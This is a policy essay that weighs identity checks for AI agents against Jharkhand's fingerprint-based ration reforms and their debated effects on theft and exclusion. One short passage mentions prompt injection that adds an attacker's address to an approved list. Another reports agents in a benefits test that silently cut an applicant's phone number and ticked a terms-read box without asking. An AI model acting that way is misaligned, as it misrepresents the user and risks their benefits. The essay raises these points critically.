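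The rules were tested on agents doing simulated office, banking, travel and customer-service tasks. The checker raised an alarm in 22 (7.4%) of the 298 runs in which the agent had broken no rule. In 15 of the 22, the user had named the recipient only in free text. One user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, but the rule allowed only addresses from a list drawn up before the task began, and hers wasn't on it.

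The other seven alarms came from ambiguous rules. One rule required the agent to read a file before sharing it outside the company. An alarm went off when a user asked the agent to send a specific file to an outside colleague and the agent sent it without opening it. Another rule, meant to stop agents from getting stuck in a loop, flagged an agent that had reread a list of labels while working through them.

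A few of the 22 weren't entirely false. In two of the 15 free-text cases the agent had also made a real mistake, once by sending money to a placeholder account, and human reviewers counted one of the other seven as a genuine breach. That leaves at most 19 runs in which the agent had plainly done nothing wrong.

None of these alarms stopped an action, because the checker looks at the records afterwards. A bank or an email service that ran the same rule before each action would have blocked the message to the wife. How often this would happen to real users is unknown. All 15 free-text cases came from a single set of 194 runs, on tasks that researchers wrote. But people do say "send it to my sister", and few keep a formal list of approved recipients.

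Better records didn't help with this. When Hua and colleagues changed some of the agents to log more, the checker caught 79.8% of the runs with real violations, up from 63.6%, and false alarms rose from 20 to 22. They conclude that handling a recipient named only in a message requires software that can be trusted to interpret language. But attackers also write in ordinary language, so if the approved list grew whenever an address appeared in some text, a planted instruction could add the attacker's. The strict rule guards against this, though it also blocks the wife's email.

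### Rules that are out of date

The lender's agents also enforced an outdated rule. The lender had required some applicants to go through an extra identity check, but its compliance team dropped this requirement for anyone above a certain credit score. The new policy document reached the system automatically, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept asking applicants above that score for the extra check.

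Internal auditors found the problem, not the system's own monitoring. The old document still had its approval, so checking any single case against the approved policy would have found nothing wrong. Guda and colleagues don't say how many people were affected or how long the problem lasted. The older process had handled about 100 cases a day. If the agents handled a similar number, about 700 applications a week would have gone through the old rule, though only those above the threshold would have had a needless check.

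Nor do they report whether the extra check cost anyone credit they would otherwise have got.

The paper is also inconsistent about the cause. In one place, the wait for human approval caused the failure, and in another, the firm added the approval step afterwards as the remedy. Either way, the proposed repair is to treat an unapproved new version as a warning and send affected cases to a human reviewer. That would stop agents applying an outdated rule, but people who would have had an answer the same day could wait a week.

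India's ration shops had the same gap between a rule and its enforcement, because dealers kept sending people home after failed scans despite the central government's instructions to the states. A dealer knows the person in front of him and can be persuaded, but software that follows an old document will refuse everyone it covers until somebody changes the document.

### Acting for someone else

So far one person has had one agent. Many of the people who most need help don't live that way.

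In a hypothetical case, Farah manages her father's pension with the help of an agent that is good with forms. He is 84 and lives two hours away. If the agent presents Farah's identity, the pension website correctly refuses it, because she has no rights over her father's record. If she signs in with his password, the site can't tell her from him, its codes go to his phone, and the log records everything as his doing. The proper way is for her father to sign in himself and approve the agent's permissions on his own screen, but he asked Farah to help so that he wouldn't have to do any of that.

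Ration rules handle this better in one respect. Any member on the card can usually collect for the household, so a grandfather doesn't have to authorise anybody on the day. But someone living alone, like Devaki Bai in Delhi, has no other member to send unless the state lets her name an outsider. A relative can also collect the grain and keep it without the shop's records showing anything wrong.

A pension website could keep a similar list of people who may act for each claimant. It would have to grant much narrower powers than a ration card does, because a dishonest relative can take at most a month's rice from a ration shop but may be able to redirect every future payment from a pension account. Permission to renew, without the power to change the bank details, would cover most of what Farah needs. The delegation designs described earlier could express that limit, but they give Farah no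 way to hold such a permission on her father's behalf without his operating the software.

South's paper for the OpenID Foundation identifies a different gap for agents that act for several people. The underlying standard, OAuth, is designed for software that acts for one human with some of that human's permissions. South's example is a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat. The agent has access to salaries because the finance chief does, and it may reveal them to colleagues who don't. There is no standard way to limit the agent to what everyone in the chat is allowed to see.

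That limit would be right for the chat but useless for Farah. She isn't allowed to see any of her father's record in her own name, so they have no permissions in common, and an agent restricted to shared permissions could do nothing. Helpers need an agent that keeps each person's permissions separate and uses one set at a time.

The strongest case is a village worker who does the paperwork for 30 people on her own phone. India's anganwadi workers already do something like this when they photograph each woman who collects food. To the extent that this works, it is because the government's app was built for a worker with many beneficiaries. Consumer agents are designed for one owner per device, so the village worker would have to sign in and out 30 times or keep 30 people's credentials on her phone. If some of them have no phone, their verification codes will probably go to hers, and each code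 will show only that she is present.

When one worker manages 30 pensions from one phone, it looks like theft to a fraud team, and sometimes it is. If a website blocks the phone for this reason, or the worker loses it, 30 people lose access on the same day. There are no published figures on how often this happens to people who rely on a shared device, with or without an agent.

Guardians present a further problem. Their authority comes from a court or the law rather than from the person they act for, often because that person can't consent. The design by South and colleagues requires the person to sign the grant, which a man with advanced dementia can't do. The access tokens in South's later paper name only the user who gave permission and the agent, but a guardian's case also involves the person under guardianship. If the token names the guardian as the user, the guardian appears to be a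 stranger asking for someone else's record. If it names the man with dementia, it records consent he never gave. The website would also need to check whether the guardianship covers money and is still in force. The food programme solved a simple version of this problem for small children by scanning a parent instead.

Some people can't read the consent screen because they are blind, never learned to read, or don't know its language. They can tell an agent what they want by speaking, but someone still has to approve the formal version. If a relative reads it out, the relative in effect makes the choice, and if the agent does, the person has to trust the agent's account of what it is asking to do.

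Security designers have seen the danger in that second arrangement. South describes an addition to the Model Context Protocol that sends the user to a separate, trusted web page for sensitive steps such as entering a password or making a payment, so the agent's software never handles them. This protects people from a hijacked agent, but a woman who uses her agent to read web pages to her would have to get through that page without the agent's help.

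## What stricter checks gained and cost in Jharkhand

The pension website refuses Farah because a thief could use the same route into her father's account. Most checks have a similar reason, so judging one means comparing how much theft it prevents with how many entitled people it stops. Economists measured both in Jharkhand's ration shops but disagree about what the results mean.

The case for the fingerprint check runs as follows:

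1. Checking identity reduces the theft of subsidised grain.
2. The reduction depends on a check at every purchase.
3. The harm to entitled people is small, or the state can avoid it.
4. So the state should require the check.

The conclusion depends on all three claims. If theft doesn't fall, there is nothing to weigh against the harm. If an easier check would reduce theft just as much, the state could have the same savings while turning fewer people away. And if the harm is large and unavoidable, somebody has to decide how much theft the check must prevent to justify a family missing its ration.

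### How the trial worked

Jharkhand's government wanted fingerprint machines in every ration shop, and Muralidharan and colleagues worked with it to introduce them in a random order. They excluded seven of the state's 24 districts, where this reform or a related one had already begun, and drew ten at random from the other 17. Those ten had 132 sub-districts, averaging 96,000 people and 73 ration shops each. Machines arrived in 87 of them, the early areas, from August 2016. The other 45, the late areas, kept paper ledgers until April and May 2017.

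In each sub-district the researchers picked three shops, and for each shop they drew ten households from the official list. They interviewed 3,840 households, once before the machines arrived and up to three times afterwards, collecting monthly reports for January to November 2017. The sample represents 15.1 million people in 3.3 million households.

They then matched the households' answers to the government's records of what it had shipped to the shops. A household survey alone shows who went without but not what the state spent, and spending records alone show savings but not at whose expense. To compare the two, the researchers valued each item by what the household saved on it:

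value = quantity × (market price − ration price)

If rice cost 25 rupees a kilo in the market and 3 at the ration shop, the subsidy on 22 kilos would be worth 484 rupees to a family. Leakage is the value of the grain the state shipped minus the value of what households received.

By early 2017, about 91% of households in the early areas reported that their dealer was using a machine, compared with roughly 5% in the late areas. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to comparing having the check with not having it.

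### The fingerprint check by itself

In the late areas, the state shipped goods worth 579 rupees per ration card each month, and households received 463 rupees' worth. The missing 116 rupees is a leakage rate of 20%. About 15% of households got nothing in a given month, and the others got 94% of what they were due, which together account for the loss:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06 ≈ 0.20

A fingerprint check does little about either part. It can't stop a dealer from giving short weight to a correctly identified customer. Most of the households that got nothing were real. The researchers confirmed that 1.5% of the sampled cards belonged to ghosts and couldn't settle another 1.5%, so ghosts made up at most 3%.

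Leakage didn't fall in the early areas. The state shipped 12 rupees more per card, households received about one rupee less, and leakage rose by 14 rupees, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.7% of the value shipped to a rise of 6.6%, which rules out all but a tiny reduction. During these months the state still sent every shop its full allotment, whatever the machine had recorded, so a dealer who had been keeping the grain of families that got none could continue to do so.

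The check raised the share of households that received no rations by 2.4 percentage points. For the 23% of households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card before the machines came, the chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 points, from about 15%, and the average value they received fell by 49 rupees a month, or an eighth. These households were also poorer and less educated than the rest.

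A 10-point rise among the 23% of households without a linked number is 2.3 points overall, and Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that unlinked cards account for the whole increase. But among households that did have a linked number, the estimated rise was 2.3 points, which the sample was too small to distinguish from zero. The 10-point and 2.3-point rises don't average out to the overall 2.4 because the researchers lacked linking data for 12% of households. The margin of error for the linked households reaches about 5 points. Any lockouts caused by worn fingers would be in this group, since only people with a linked number get as far as the scanner, and the trial can't show whether the scanner shut out one in 50 of these households or none.

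For households that still got their grain, the average cost of collecting it rose by 17%, from 41 rupees a month to 48, as failed trips doubled and families lost some freedom to send whoever could best be spared from work. The machines cost the state another 6 rupees per card each month. Together, these costs came to about 13 rupees per card each month, and the check had so far produced no savings.

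Weak phone signals mattered less than many people had feared. About 15% of the shops had offline machines, which stored fingerprints without checking them at the time. The Wire reported that these shops ran almost exactly as they had with the old register, except that people without Aadhaar cards weren't eligible. The trial found no sign that households did worse at online shops or where the signal was poor. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the state chose which shops went offline, but it also suggests that missing Aadhaar links were the main problem.

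### When the state cut the shipments

In July 2017 the state began reconciliation, which meant subtracting each shop's recorded stock from its next shipment. It applied the policy to rice and wheat, in early and late areas at the same time, and counted everything the machines had recorded since they arrived.

In theory, this should have hurt only dishonest dealers. Suppose a shop is allotted 5,000 kilos a month and sells 85% of it, or 4,250 kilos. After eight months the records show 6,000 kilos unsold. The state ships nothing in the first month, and the dealer serves customers from stock, which leaves 1,750 kilos. It ships 3,250 in the second month and 4,250 in each month after that. Customers notice no change, and the state permanently saves 15% of the shop's allotment. But if the dealer has already sold the 6,000 kilos on the open market, the shop has no grain for its customers in the first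 month.

The machines had run for about eleven months in the early areas and two in the late ones, so the state held the average early shop responsible for 7,715 kilos and the average late shop for 3,346. The next table shows how far the value of shipments fell and who bore the loss.

| Areas and period | Fall in value shipped per card | Share that was less leakage | Share that households lost |
|---|---|---|---|
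| Late areas, July | 92 rupees (19%) | 78% | 22% |
| Late areas, four-month average | 46 rupees (9%) | 66% | 34% |
| Early areas, July | 182 rupees (37%) | 66% | 34% |
| Early areas, four-month average | 86 rupees (17%) | 51% | 49% |

Officials often cited lower shipments as proof that theft had gone down. Depending on the place and period, between a fifth and a half of the reduction was food that households would otherwise have received.

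The share of households getting nothing in July rose by 13 percentage points in areas that got the machines early and 4.3 points in areas that got them late. To estimate how many people this affected, Muralidharan and colleagues had to guess when the unstudied districts got their machines. Their estimate is 1.7 million people if those districts got them early and 1.2 million if late. Adding the roughly 300,000 people excluded by the fingerprint check alone gives the headline total of 1.5 to 2 million who lost access at some point. Most of that total comes from July, so it doesn't mean that two million people lost their rations permanently.

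### How dealers passed on the loss

A dealer who came up short could have bought grain to replace what he had sold, but the researchers heard of nobody doing so. Giving customers less than they were due was easier, because each household had to use one assigned shop and the official complaint system rarely helped anyone.

Reconciliation also gave households a reason to sign for grain they hadn't received. The next shipment depended on what the machine recorded as sold this month, so if a customer refused to scan her finger, the shop would have less to distribute next time. In a survey, households reported receiving less than the machine's log showed they had signed for. The dealer's need for a customer's fingerprint could in theory have given her more bargaining power, but in July 2017 it evidently didn't help enough.

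People also relied on dealers to explain the rules. In *Aadhaar or else*, Drèze (2017) argued that the new system had made people more dependent on dealers, because dealers understood linking and fingerprint checks. Lusiya Kullu, from Simdega district, had given her dealer photocopies of the family's Aadhaar cards several times and had received no ration since March, according to Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints*. Officially, dealers had no part in linking cards, and households were supposed to do it at special camps or a government office.

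The state suspended reconciliation in November, after four months of complaints from dealers and cardholders alike.

### "Pain without gain"

The phrase comes from a smaller study that reached much the same conclusion about the fingerprint check before the trial's results were out. In June 2017 Jean Drèze, Nazar Khalid, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi surveyed 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts of Jharkhand. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi later wrote that the check had done little to reduce leakage, partly because identity fraud hadn't been a serious problem. They said it had also excluded and humiliated people, especially widows, old people and manual workers.

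The survey had no randomised comparison group, so on its own it couldn't rule out that these households would have struggled anyway. The trial largely removed that doubt. The fieldwork describes difficulties that an average hides. For example, Ashit Kumar Nag, a hawker, often made three trips to collect one month's grain because of connection problems, and lost a day's wage each time.

Drèze and his co-authors object to the fingerprint machines as well as to the way Jharkhand introduced them. They estimate from national surveys that leakage in the state was 80–85% in the first decade of the century. It had fallen to about 20% by early 2017, before fingerprint checks reached the areas that received them late. They credit the improvement to wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and campaigns that taught people what they were owed. These reforms reduced both theft and exclusion.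 If they are right, the proper alternative to the machines was more of these reforms, and a trial that compares the machines with neglected paper ledgers makes them look better than they should.

They also noticed that reconciliation could turn a failed scan into a lost ration. In their example, Olasi is a widow who lives alone and has rough fingerprints. Under the old system, her dealer gives her rice even if the machine rejects her, because he loses nothing by it. Once the state deducts unrecorded sales from his next shipment, every kilo he gives Olasi comes out of his own stock, and he will probably stop. An override that he could use without losing grain would solve this, but in practice Jharkhand's dealers had none.

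Khalid's *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand* covers Ranchi district, which the trial left out because the machines were introduced there first. A year after the check became compulsory in Ranchi, a significant fraction of cardholders still couldn't buy their grain. A short adjustment period is unlikely to explain this, since the district contains the state capital, where technology should work better than in most of Jharkhand.

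### The government's case

India's government could fairly say that the theft was real and that its victims were poor. Subsidised grain sold for 80–90% less than the market price, so a dealer who diverted a sack kept most of its market value as profit. Drèze and Khera themselves estimated that 42% of the programme's grain failed to reach households nationally in 2011–12. Leakage in Jharkhand was much lower, at 116 rupees per card per month, but across the state's 5.6 million ration households it still came to something like 7.8 billion rupees a year. Without a reliable record of sales, the state also had to ship full allotments on trust.

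In the Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based Biometric Authentication* (2019), the ministry told parliament that computerising the programme was meant to reduce leakage, stop the diversion of grain and eliminate bogus ration cards. It cited the Supreme Court's September 2018 ruling, which allowed the government to require authentication each time a person receives a benefit, provided that no genuine beneficiary loses out when the check fails. The ministry said it had told states to provide exceptions for such failures.

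Evidence from Jharkhand weighs against each part of this case. Ghost cards made up at most 3% of cards there, so few were left to purge, and most of the cards the state cancelled belonged to real households. The instructions on exceptions didn't reach many shops. In Rajya Sabha's *Aadhaar-based biometric authentication* (2017), a minister said that the government had written to all states on 24 October 2017 asking them to comply strictly with its rules against denying grain, and had written again to Jharkhand's chief secretary in December. Those rules dated from February, and the machines had been running in parts of the state since the previous August.

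A member of parliament had asked whether the government had conducted, or knew of, any study of the check's effects. In its 2019 reply, the ministry said that no study had been conducted. Drèze and his co-authors had published their study more than a year earlier, and the surveys for the randomised trial, which was run with Jharkhand's government, were finished. By then about a third of India's ration households were collecting their grain after an Aadhaar check.

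### The argument over leakage

The first version of the trial paper appeared in February 2020, and that September Drèze, Khera and Somanchi published a critique on the policy website Ideas for India. The two sides mainly disagree about whether reconciliation reduced theft in any sense that matters. They dispute few of the facts, and both accept that the fingerprint check alone excluded people without reducing theft and that households lost a great deal of grain when reconciliation began.

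The dispute began when critics objected that newspaper articles and a tweet implied that a randomised experiment had shown leakage falling. The fall came from a comparison of months before and after July 2017, with no group left out of reconciliation, and the randomised part of the study did not show it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied that they had not intended to mislead anyone but agreed that they should have distinguished the two parts of the study.

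They then defended the before-and-after comparison, mostly persuasively. Shipments and leakage had been steady for six months and dropped abruptly in the month the policy began. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state didn't reconcile, showed no such drop. The fall was larger in the early areas, which were chosen at random and where shops had more recorded stock. They also noted that the critics accepted another finding based on the same method, that households lost grain.

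Drèze and colleagues had a better objection, about what "leakage" meant in those months. Suppose a dealer has 2,000 kilos of unsold rice in his storeroom. The surveys counted that rice as leakage when it arrived, because no household received it. In July the state ships him nothing and he hands out the 2,000 kilos, so measured leakage is minus 2,000 kilos, although nobody has become more honest. The critics call the episode a temporary recovery of past leakage, and some of it surely was. How much is unknown, because nobody measured what was in the storerooms.

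They also pointed out how quickly the gains disappeared. The trial paper's estimates for the early areas imply the following changes from the earlier trend, in rupees per card for rice and wheat:

| Month in 2017 | Shipped by the state | Received by households | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | −182 | −62 | −121 |
| August | −118 | −49 | −70 |
| September | −54 | −36 | −19 |
| October | +10 | −23 | +32 |

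The figures come from a straight line fitted through the four months, so the October row is approximate. On this estimate, leakage was higher by the end than before reconciliation, while households were still getting less.

Muralidharan and colleagues replied that by October the state was hardly enforcing the policy. Dealers had pressed for exemptions, and official records showed many of them holding negative amounts of grain, which is impossible. The researchers regard July, when officials followed the rules most closely, as the best guide to the long run. They therefore emphasised the July split, 66% from less leakage and 34% from less food, over the four-month split of 51% and 49%.

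The July results give a reasonable picture of how the written rules affect a shop, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a state government tries to apply those rules, because the policy also led to lobbying by dealers and public anger. July was also the month when the most stock came out of storerooms, which makes leakage look lower than it was.

The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from the dealers' expectations. In March 2017, dealers in the early areas reported profits 18% lower than dealers in the late areas, although their shipments hadn't changed. They also expected the going bribe for a new shop licence to be 72% lower. A licence is worth a large bribe only if its owner expects to steal for years, so the lower figure suggests that dealers thought the profits from stealing were ending. But only about a third of the dealers answered the question about bribes, and they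 answered it before the state backed down.

In their closing comment, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said their main concern had always been the lack of convincing evidence, from a randomised experiment or otherwise, that the reduction had lasted. They were right that the study has none.

### The clean-slate estimate

The experimenters' most hopeful claim is that Jharkhand could have cut theft without hurting anyone if it had held dealers responsible only for new grain and not for old stock. Much of the dispute over avoidable harm depends on whether this is true, and the evidence for it is a calculation about a policy that nobody tried.

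The calculation compares shops that owed different amounts. A crude version needs only figures already given. In July, households lost 20 rupees' worth of grain per card in the late areas, where the average shop owed 3,346 kilos, and 62 rupees' worth in the early areas, where it owed 7,715:

(62 − 20) ÷ (7,715 − 3,346) ≈ 0.0096 rupees per kilo owed

Extending this line back to a shop that owes nothing gives a gain of about 12 rupees instead of the 20-rupee loss. In the paper's version, which uses each shop's stock per ration card, households gain 7 rupees, too small to distinguish from zero, and leakage falls by 66 rupees, or 77% of its January 2017 level.

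Drèze and colleagues called this an opaque extrapolation from noisy data that relied on "an instrumental variable of doubtful validity". Researchers use an instrumental variable, here the random date on which a shop got its machine, to isolate the effect of something they couldn't randomise directly. Muralidharan and colleagues found the criticism puzzling, since the dates were random. They added that the method fails only if having the machine longer affected households in July other than through the stock owed, and that nobody had suggested how it might.

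Dealers in the early areas also had nine more months to learn the machine's weaknesses, including how to take a fingerprint without handing over grain. If that practice reduced the grain households received in July, the calculation wrongly attributes the loss to old stock, and resetting the stock records wouldn't have prevented it. The size of any such effect is unknown.

The size of the predicted gain is also uncertain. The crude line predicts that leakage falls by about 35 rupees, roughly half the paper's figure. It ignores differences in the number of cards each shop serves, so it doesn't show that the paper is wrong, but it does show that the estimate depends heavily on how the line is drawn. However, 64% of shops owed less than a month's supply, so a shop that owed nothing isn't far outside the range of the data.

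Forgiving old stock would plausibly have prevented most of the harm in July. The claim that it would have prevented all of the harm is weaker, partly because the estimate is of the average value that households received. Olasi could have got nothing even if the average rose by 7 rupees.

### A fingerprint at every purchase

The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests about whether savings depend on checking a fingerprint at every purchase. Reconciliation needs a record of what each shop sold, but Muralidharan and colleagues agree that it doesn't need a live comparison with a central database. They suggest checking the list of beneficiaries from time to time instead of at every sale. Drèze and colleagues would use smart cards to record sales. The earlier smart-card scheme that Muralidharan and colleagues had studied in Andhra Pradesh cut leakage without hurting beneficiaries.

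So the state may have been able to prevent rampant theft without the fingerprint check it imposed. It needed a record that dealers would find hard to forge, and the fingerprint records were imperfect. According to Drèze and colleagues, some dealers told customers that a successful scan had failed, and others took fingerprints on one day and gave out grain on another.

The experimenters have one good argument for live checks. If a family can collect its grain at any shop in the country, each shop has to know at once whether the family has already collected this month's ration elsewhere. Letting families choose their shop would help migrant labourers and let customers leave a dishonest dealer, which ought to improve their bargaining position everywhere. Drèze and colleagues expect such a complex reform to repeat Jharkhand's chaos on a larger scale. The trial can't settle this disagreement because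 every household in it had one assigned shop.

Muralidharan and colleagues think the technology mattered less than what each state used it for. Andhra Pradesh aimed to improve the service, gave staff generous powers to override a failed check, and passed the savings on to beneficiaries, while Jharkhand aimed to save money and kept the savings.

### What has happened since

The paper by Muralidharan and colleagues appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. Its conclusions are the same as in the 2021 version: corruption fell, 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point, and most of the harm came from how the state managed the change.

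That last judgement depends partly on linking. By May 2018 more than 99% of ration cards in the study areas had at least one linked Aadhaar number, so the group that lost most in the trial had almost disappeared. Some of that increase came from cancelling unlinked cards. The Wire later reported official figures showing that 6.9 million of the 26.2 million people on Jharkhand's ration lists had no linked number of their own. Under the central government's rules a household with one linked member should still get its full ration, but if that member is ill, away for work or has worn fingerprints, nobody else in the family can pass the check.

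Jharkhand brought reconciliation back in August 2018. This would have been a natural way to test the experimenters' prediction that the harm would fade, but their surveys had ended the previous year. In 2020, Drèze and colleagues described the consequences as unknown.

### Whose adviser

People who agree on the numbers could still disagree about whether the savings justified the losses. Over the four months, reconciliation in the early areas saved the state 86 rupees per card per month, about half of it at the expense of households. Someone who expects the losses to be temporary and thinks the public money could pay for other things might accept that. The loss looks different to a family that got nothing in July, because a month's full entitlement was worth about 14% of the poverty line for an average household. The family could still collect July's grain in August, before the claim lapsed,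 but only if the dealer had any to give.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi trace the difference to whom one is advising. An adviser to the government might recommend further uses of Aadhaar if officials paid more attention to how beneficiaries were treated. Someone advising the beneficiaries would have to consider how likely that was, and the three thought Jharkhand's government very unlikely to become more attentive soon. Muralidharan and colleagues describe what a careful state could achieve with fingerprint checks, but they too have warned that nothing guarantees the technology will serve beneficiaries, and they want researchers to push for uses that do.

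## Whether the ration and pension record applies to AI agents

Officials deciding whether to put identity checks in front of AI agents have almost no data about agents. They do have the record of the ration shops, which is useful only as far as the two settings are alike. The inference from one to the other needs five premises:

1. The people who lacked what the ration check required also lack what agent checks require.
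2. The check on agents is compulsory, as the fingerprint scan was.
3. A person whom the service refuses can't get the same thing elsewhere.
4. Whoever runs the check doesn't bear the cost of refusing the wrong people.
5. Nobody with the power to fix the refusals sees them.

If all five are true of a service, wrongful refusals there are likely to last, because they hit the same people each time, those people have no way around them, and no official has a reason to act. If even one is false, the harm can shrink a lot. For example, a family that can walk to another shop still gets its rice for the month and loses only an afternoon.

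### Credentials and compulsion

Identity checks for AI agents rely more on phones than on fingerprints, and poor people often lack phones too. mRelief, a nonprofit that helps Americans apply for food benefits, told OpenAI that 21% of people earning under $30,000 a year have no access to a smartphone. In India 85.5% of households own at least one, according to Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says*, but a shared phone may be with a family member who is somewhere else. Renu's codes for her take-home rations went to a phone in Delhi.

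The first premise holds fairly well for pensions, food benefits and public health insurance, whose users are disproportionately old, ill or poor. It is weaker for banking, because anyone whose agent can reach a bank account has already passed the bank's checks once. It mostly fails for shopping agents, because their owners need a phone and a card to begin with.

Even for benefits, the people locked out by ration and pension checks only partly overlap with those locked out by checks on AI agents. A labourer whose fingerprints are too worn to scan might pass the checks on an agent with a working phone. A blind accountant with perfect papers would have no trouble at a ration shop, but a website might not recognise her agent.

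The second premise is the weakest at present, since hardly anyone has to use an agent. If a website refuses someone's agent, she can still fill in the form herself, provided she can read it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no digital identity framework now in force covers AI agents, although a draft law in Vietnam would give software electronic identities and link each identity to the software's owner.

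Optional identity systems can become mandatory. Aadhaar began as a voluntary number. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes it as now mandatory for all citizens. This is an overstatement, because the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling stopped the government from requiring it for bank accounts and phone numbers. But families needed it to get their rations. Since July 2025, Vietnam has required businesses to hold an electronic identity account to use public services, and a government could extend a rule like that to individuals or to their agents.

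### Other providers, costs and visibility

Each household in Jharkhand had one assigned shop, and Ruth has one benefits office, with no alternative to either. A shopper whose agent is blocked can usually buy from another site, since about four in five of the popular websites that Chen and colleagues tested let a ChatGPT agent in. A bank customer can also switch, but banks in one country check identity under much the same rules, so a person who can't produce the right document for one will probably fail at the next. Health care varies even more. A clinic with a receptionist can sort out a failed login in minutes, but a poor patient on public insurance has no other insurer to turn to.

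A wrongful refusal also costs some services more than others. A shop that turns away a customer's agent loses the sale if the customer gives up or goes to a rival. If she comes back and buys by hand, the shop loses nothing, which may be part of why Amazon was willing to go to court to keep an agent out. A bank loses a customer, but a poor customer brings in little. The lender that turned away one applicant in nine did so partly because of cost. A benefits office saves money when it wrongly refuses an entitled person, unless she appeals or a court gets involved.

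Agents also create a demand pressure that ration shops never faced. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases across 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders attributed a surge in demand on a government service to AI. Officials made the attribution in 58 of them. The method can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and nearly all the cases involve people who wrote something with a chatbot and submitted it by hand.

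Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. These courts hear disputes about benefits, so some of the additional claims may come from entitled people who could never have managed an appeal before. To the courts, those claims look the same as nuisance claims.

Governments can respond by adding staff and redesigning services, or by charging fees, limiting submissions and requiring people to come in person. Schmitz and colleagues expect the second set of measures to come faster, often making access less fair. They recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services ahead of time so that governments can avoid that choice. For most people a login is easier than a fee or a trip, but someone who can't log in might prefer the fee.

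The last premise, that refusals go unseen, may be false for agents. When a website refuses an agent, both the site and the agent can keep a record of it, whereas a woman sent home by a ration dealer has only her word. But website operators, security companies and AI developers hold these records separately, and a site's log will probably show a blocked bot, not a pensioner who missed a deadline. Officials who test the site may find nothing wrong. *RADAR* (2026), a study of whether AI systems can reach public services, points out that bot controls and other design choices, which most human users never notice, can determine whether an agent reaches a service. People who give up before asking an agent for help leave no record.

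For pensions and public health insurance, the premises about credentials, monopoly and cost are well supported, and the main one that doesn't hold is compulsion. For online shopping, only the premise about visibility has much support. An argument based on India's record that treats all AI agents alike will be wrong about many of them.

### How agents could let more people in

The best reason to doubt this inference is that most people who lose benefits get stuck on forms, documents and deadlines, and never fail an identity check. For example, 17 million people lost Medicaid, the US public health insurance for poor people, for procedural reasons in the review that followed the pandemic, according to Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*. If agents help even a modest share of such people keep their benefits, the gain could be much larger than any loss from identity checks.

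Schmitz and colleagues explain how this might work using a standard division of administrative burden into three costs. Learning costs fall when an agent reads the rules and works out what a person is owed. Compliance costs fall when it fills in forms, attaches documents and watches deadlines. Psychological costs fall when the agent, rather than the person, makes the fourth phone call about a lost application. Simpler tools have raised demand before, as when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services and reports rose by 33%.

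In the Indian cases, an agent could notice that a pensioner's name differs across three databases and draft the correction. An agent that spoke the language of Santoshi Kumari's family could have filed the complaint they never made, if they had had a phone to run it on.

Current models are good enough to make this plausible. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) tested agents on 321 simulated tasks based on Indian payments, tax returns, forms, travel and customer support, some of them in Hindi. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 315 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 302 and the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 205. The tasks used simplified rules and no live government systems. A free service for poor people is more likely to run on a cheap model like Haiku, which failed more than a third of the tasks.

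Propel, an American company that makes an app for people on food benefits, tested ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on the real application websites for SNAP, the federal programme once known as food stamps. Its staff asked the agents to fill in applications in California and Florida for an invented woman, Jane Smith, without submitting them. Both agents found the right site, but neither finished within an hour without help. Claude detected that Jane's bank statement didn't match the balance on her form, the kind of error that gets people refused.

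But the staff had also given Jane a phone number with too many digits, and both agents cut it to the first ten without asking. If this had been a real application, the office's texts would have gone to a stranger, and Jane could have ended up in Ruth's position because of her own agent. Both agents also ticked the box confirming that the applicant had read the legal terms. This was an informal test, and newer models would probably do better. The best model scored 76.93% in October on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of guidance on SNAP.

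Nava, a company that builds government software, ran a randomised trial of a chatbot for staff, in which 125 caseworkers answered questions about hypothetical clients and saw the chatbot's answers. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, with the biggest gains in the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, use of the tool tended to decline over time. Better answers from caseworkers ought to help claimants, but the trial didn't measure whether they did.

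*Decreasing SNAP denial rates*, from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, describes a more relevant trial, though it involved no AI. A US government team randomly assigned 33,574 online applicants to get either basic text messages or texts with a link to a new document uploader. The uploader didn't require an email and password, and people could photograph their papers. Denials for incomplete information fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 186 people among the 16,921 who got the link. The trial can't separate the effect of dropping the login from the effect of easier uploading. Still, more people got past a hurdle when a public agency asked for less proof of identity at one step.

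No published trial seems to have counted how many more people received a benefit because an agent applied for them. The nearest Indian claim is in an opinion article, *India’s AI-Driven agent state needs a sustainable foundation* (2026). Yadav writes there that the state of Chhattisgarh raised welfare applications from 3 million a year to nearly 7 million with a platform whose AI layer can warn applicants about likely reasons for rejection. The article gives no figures for how many of those applications succeeded or how much the AI contributed.

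### Doot

India also has a proposal, called Doot after the Hindi word for a messenger, to give every citizen, including the poor, a personal AI agent. According to Hospitality Today's *Doot* (2026), which summarises the whitepaper's design, one part of the agent would run on the citizen's phone and handle conversation and personal data, while a copy in the cloud would do the heavier reasoning. The agent would use Aadhaar for identity, DigiLocker (the state's digital document wallet) to store papers and its memory, and the Unified Payments Interface to move money. The citizen would have to confirm risky actions such as payments.

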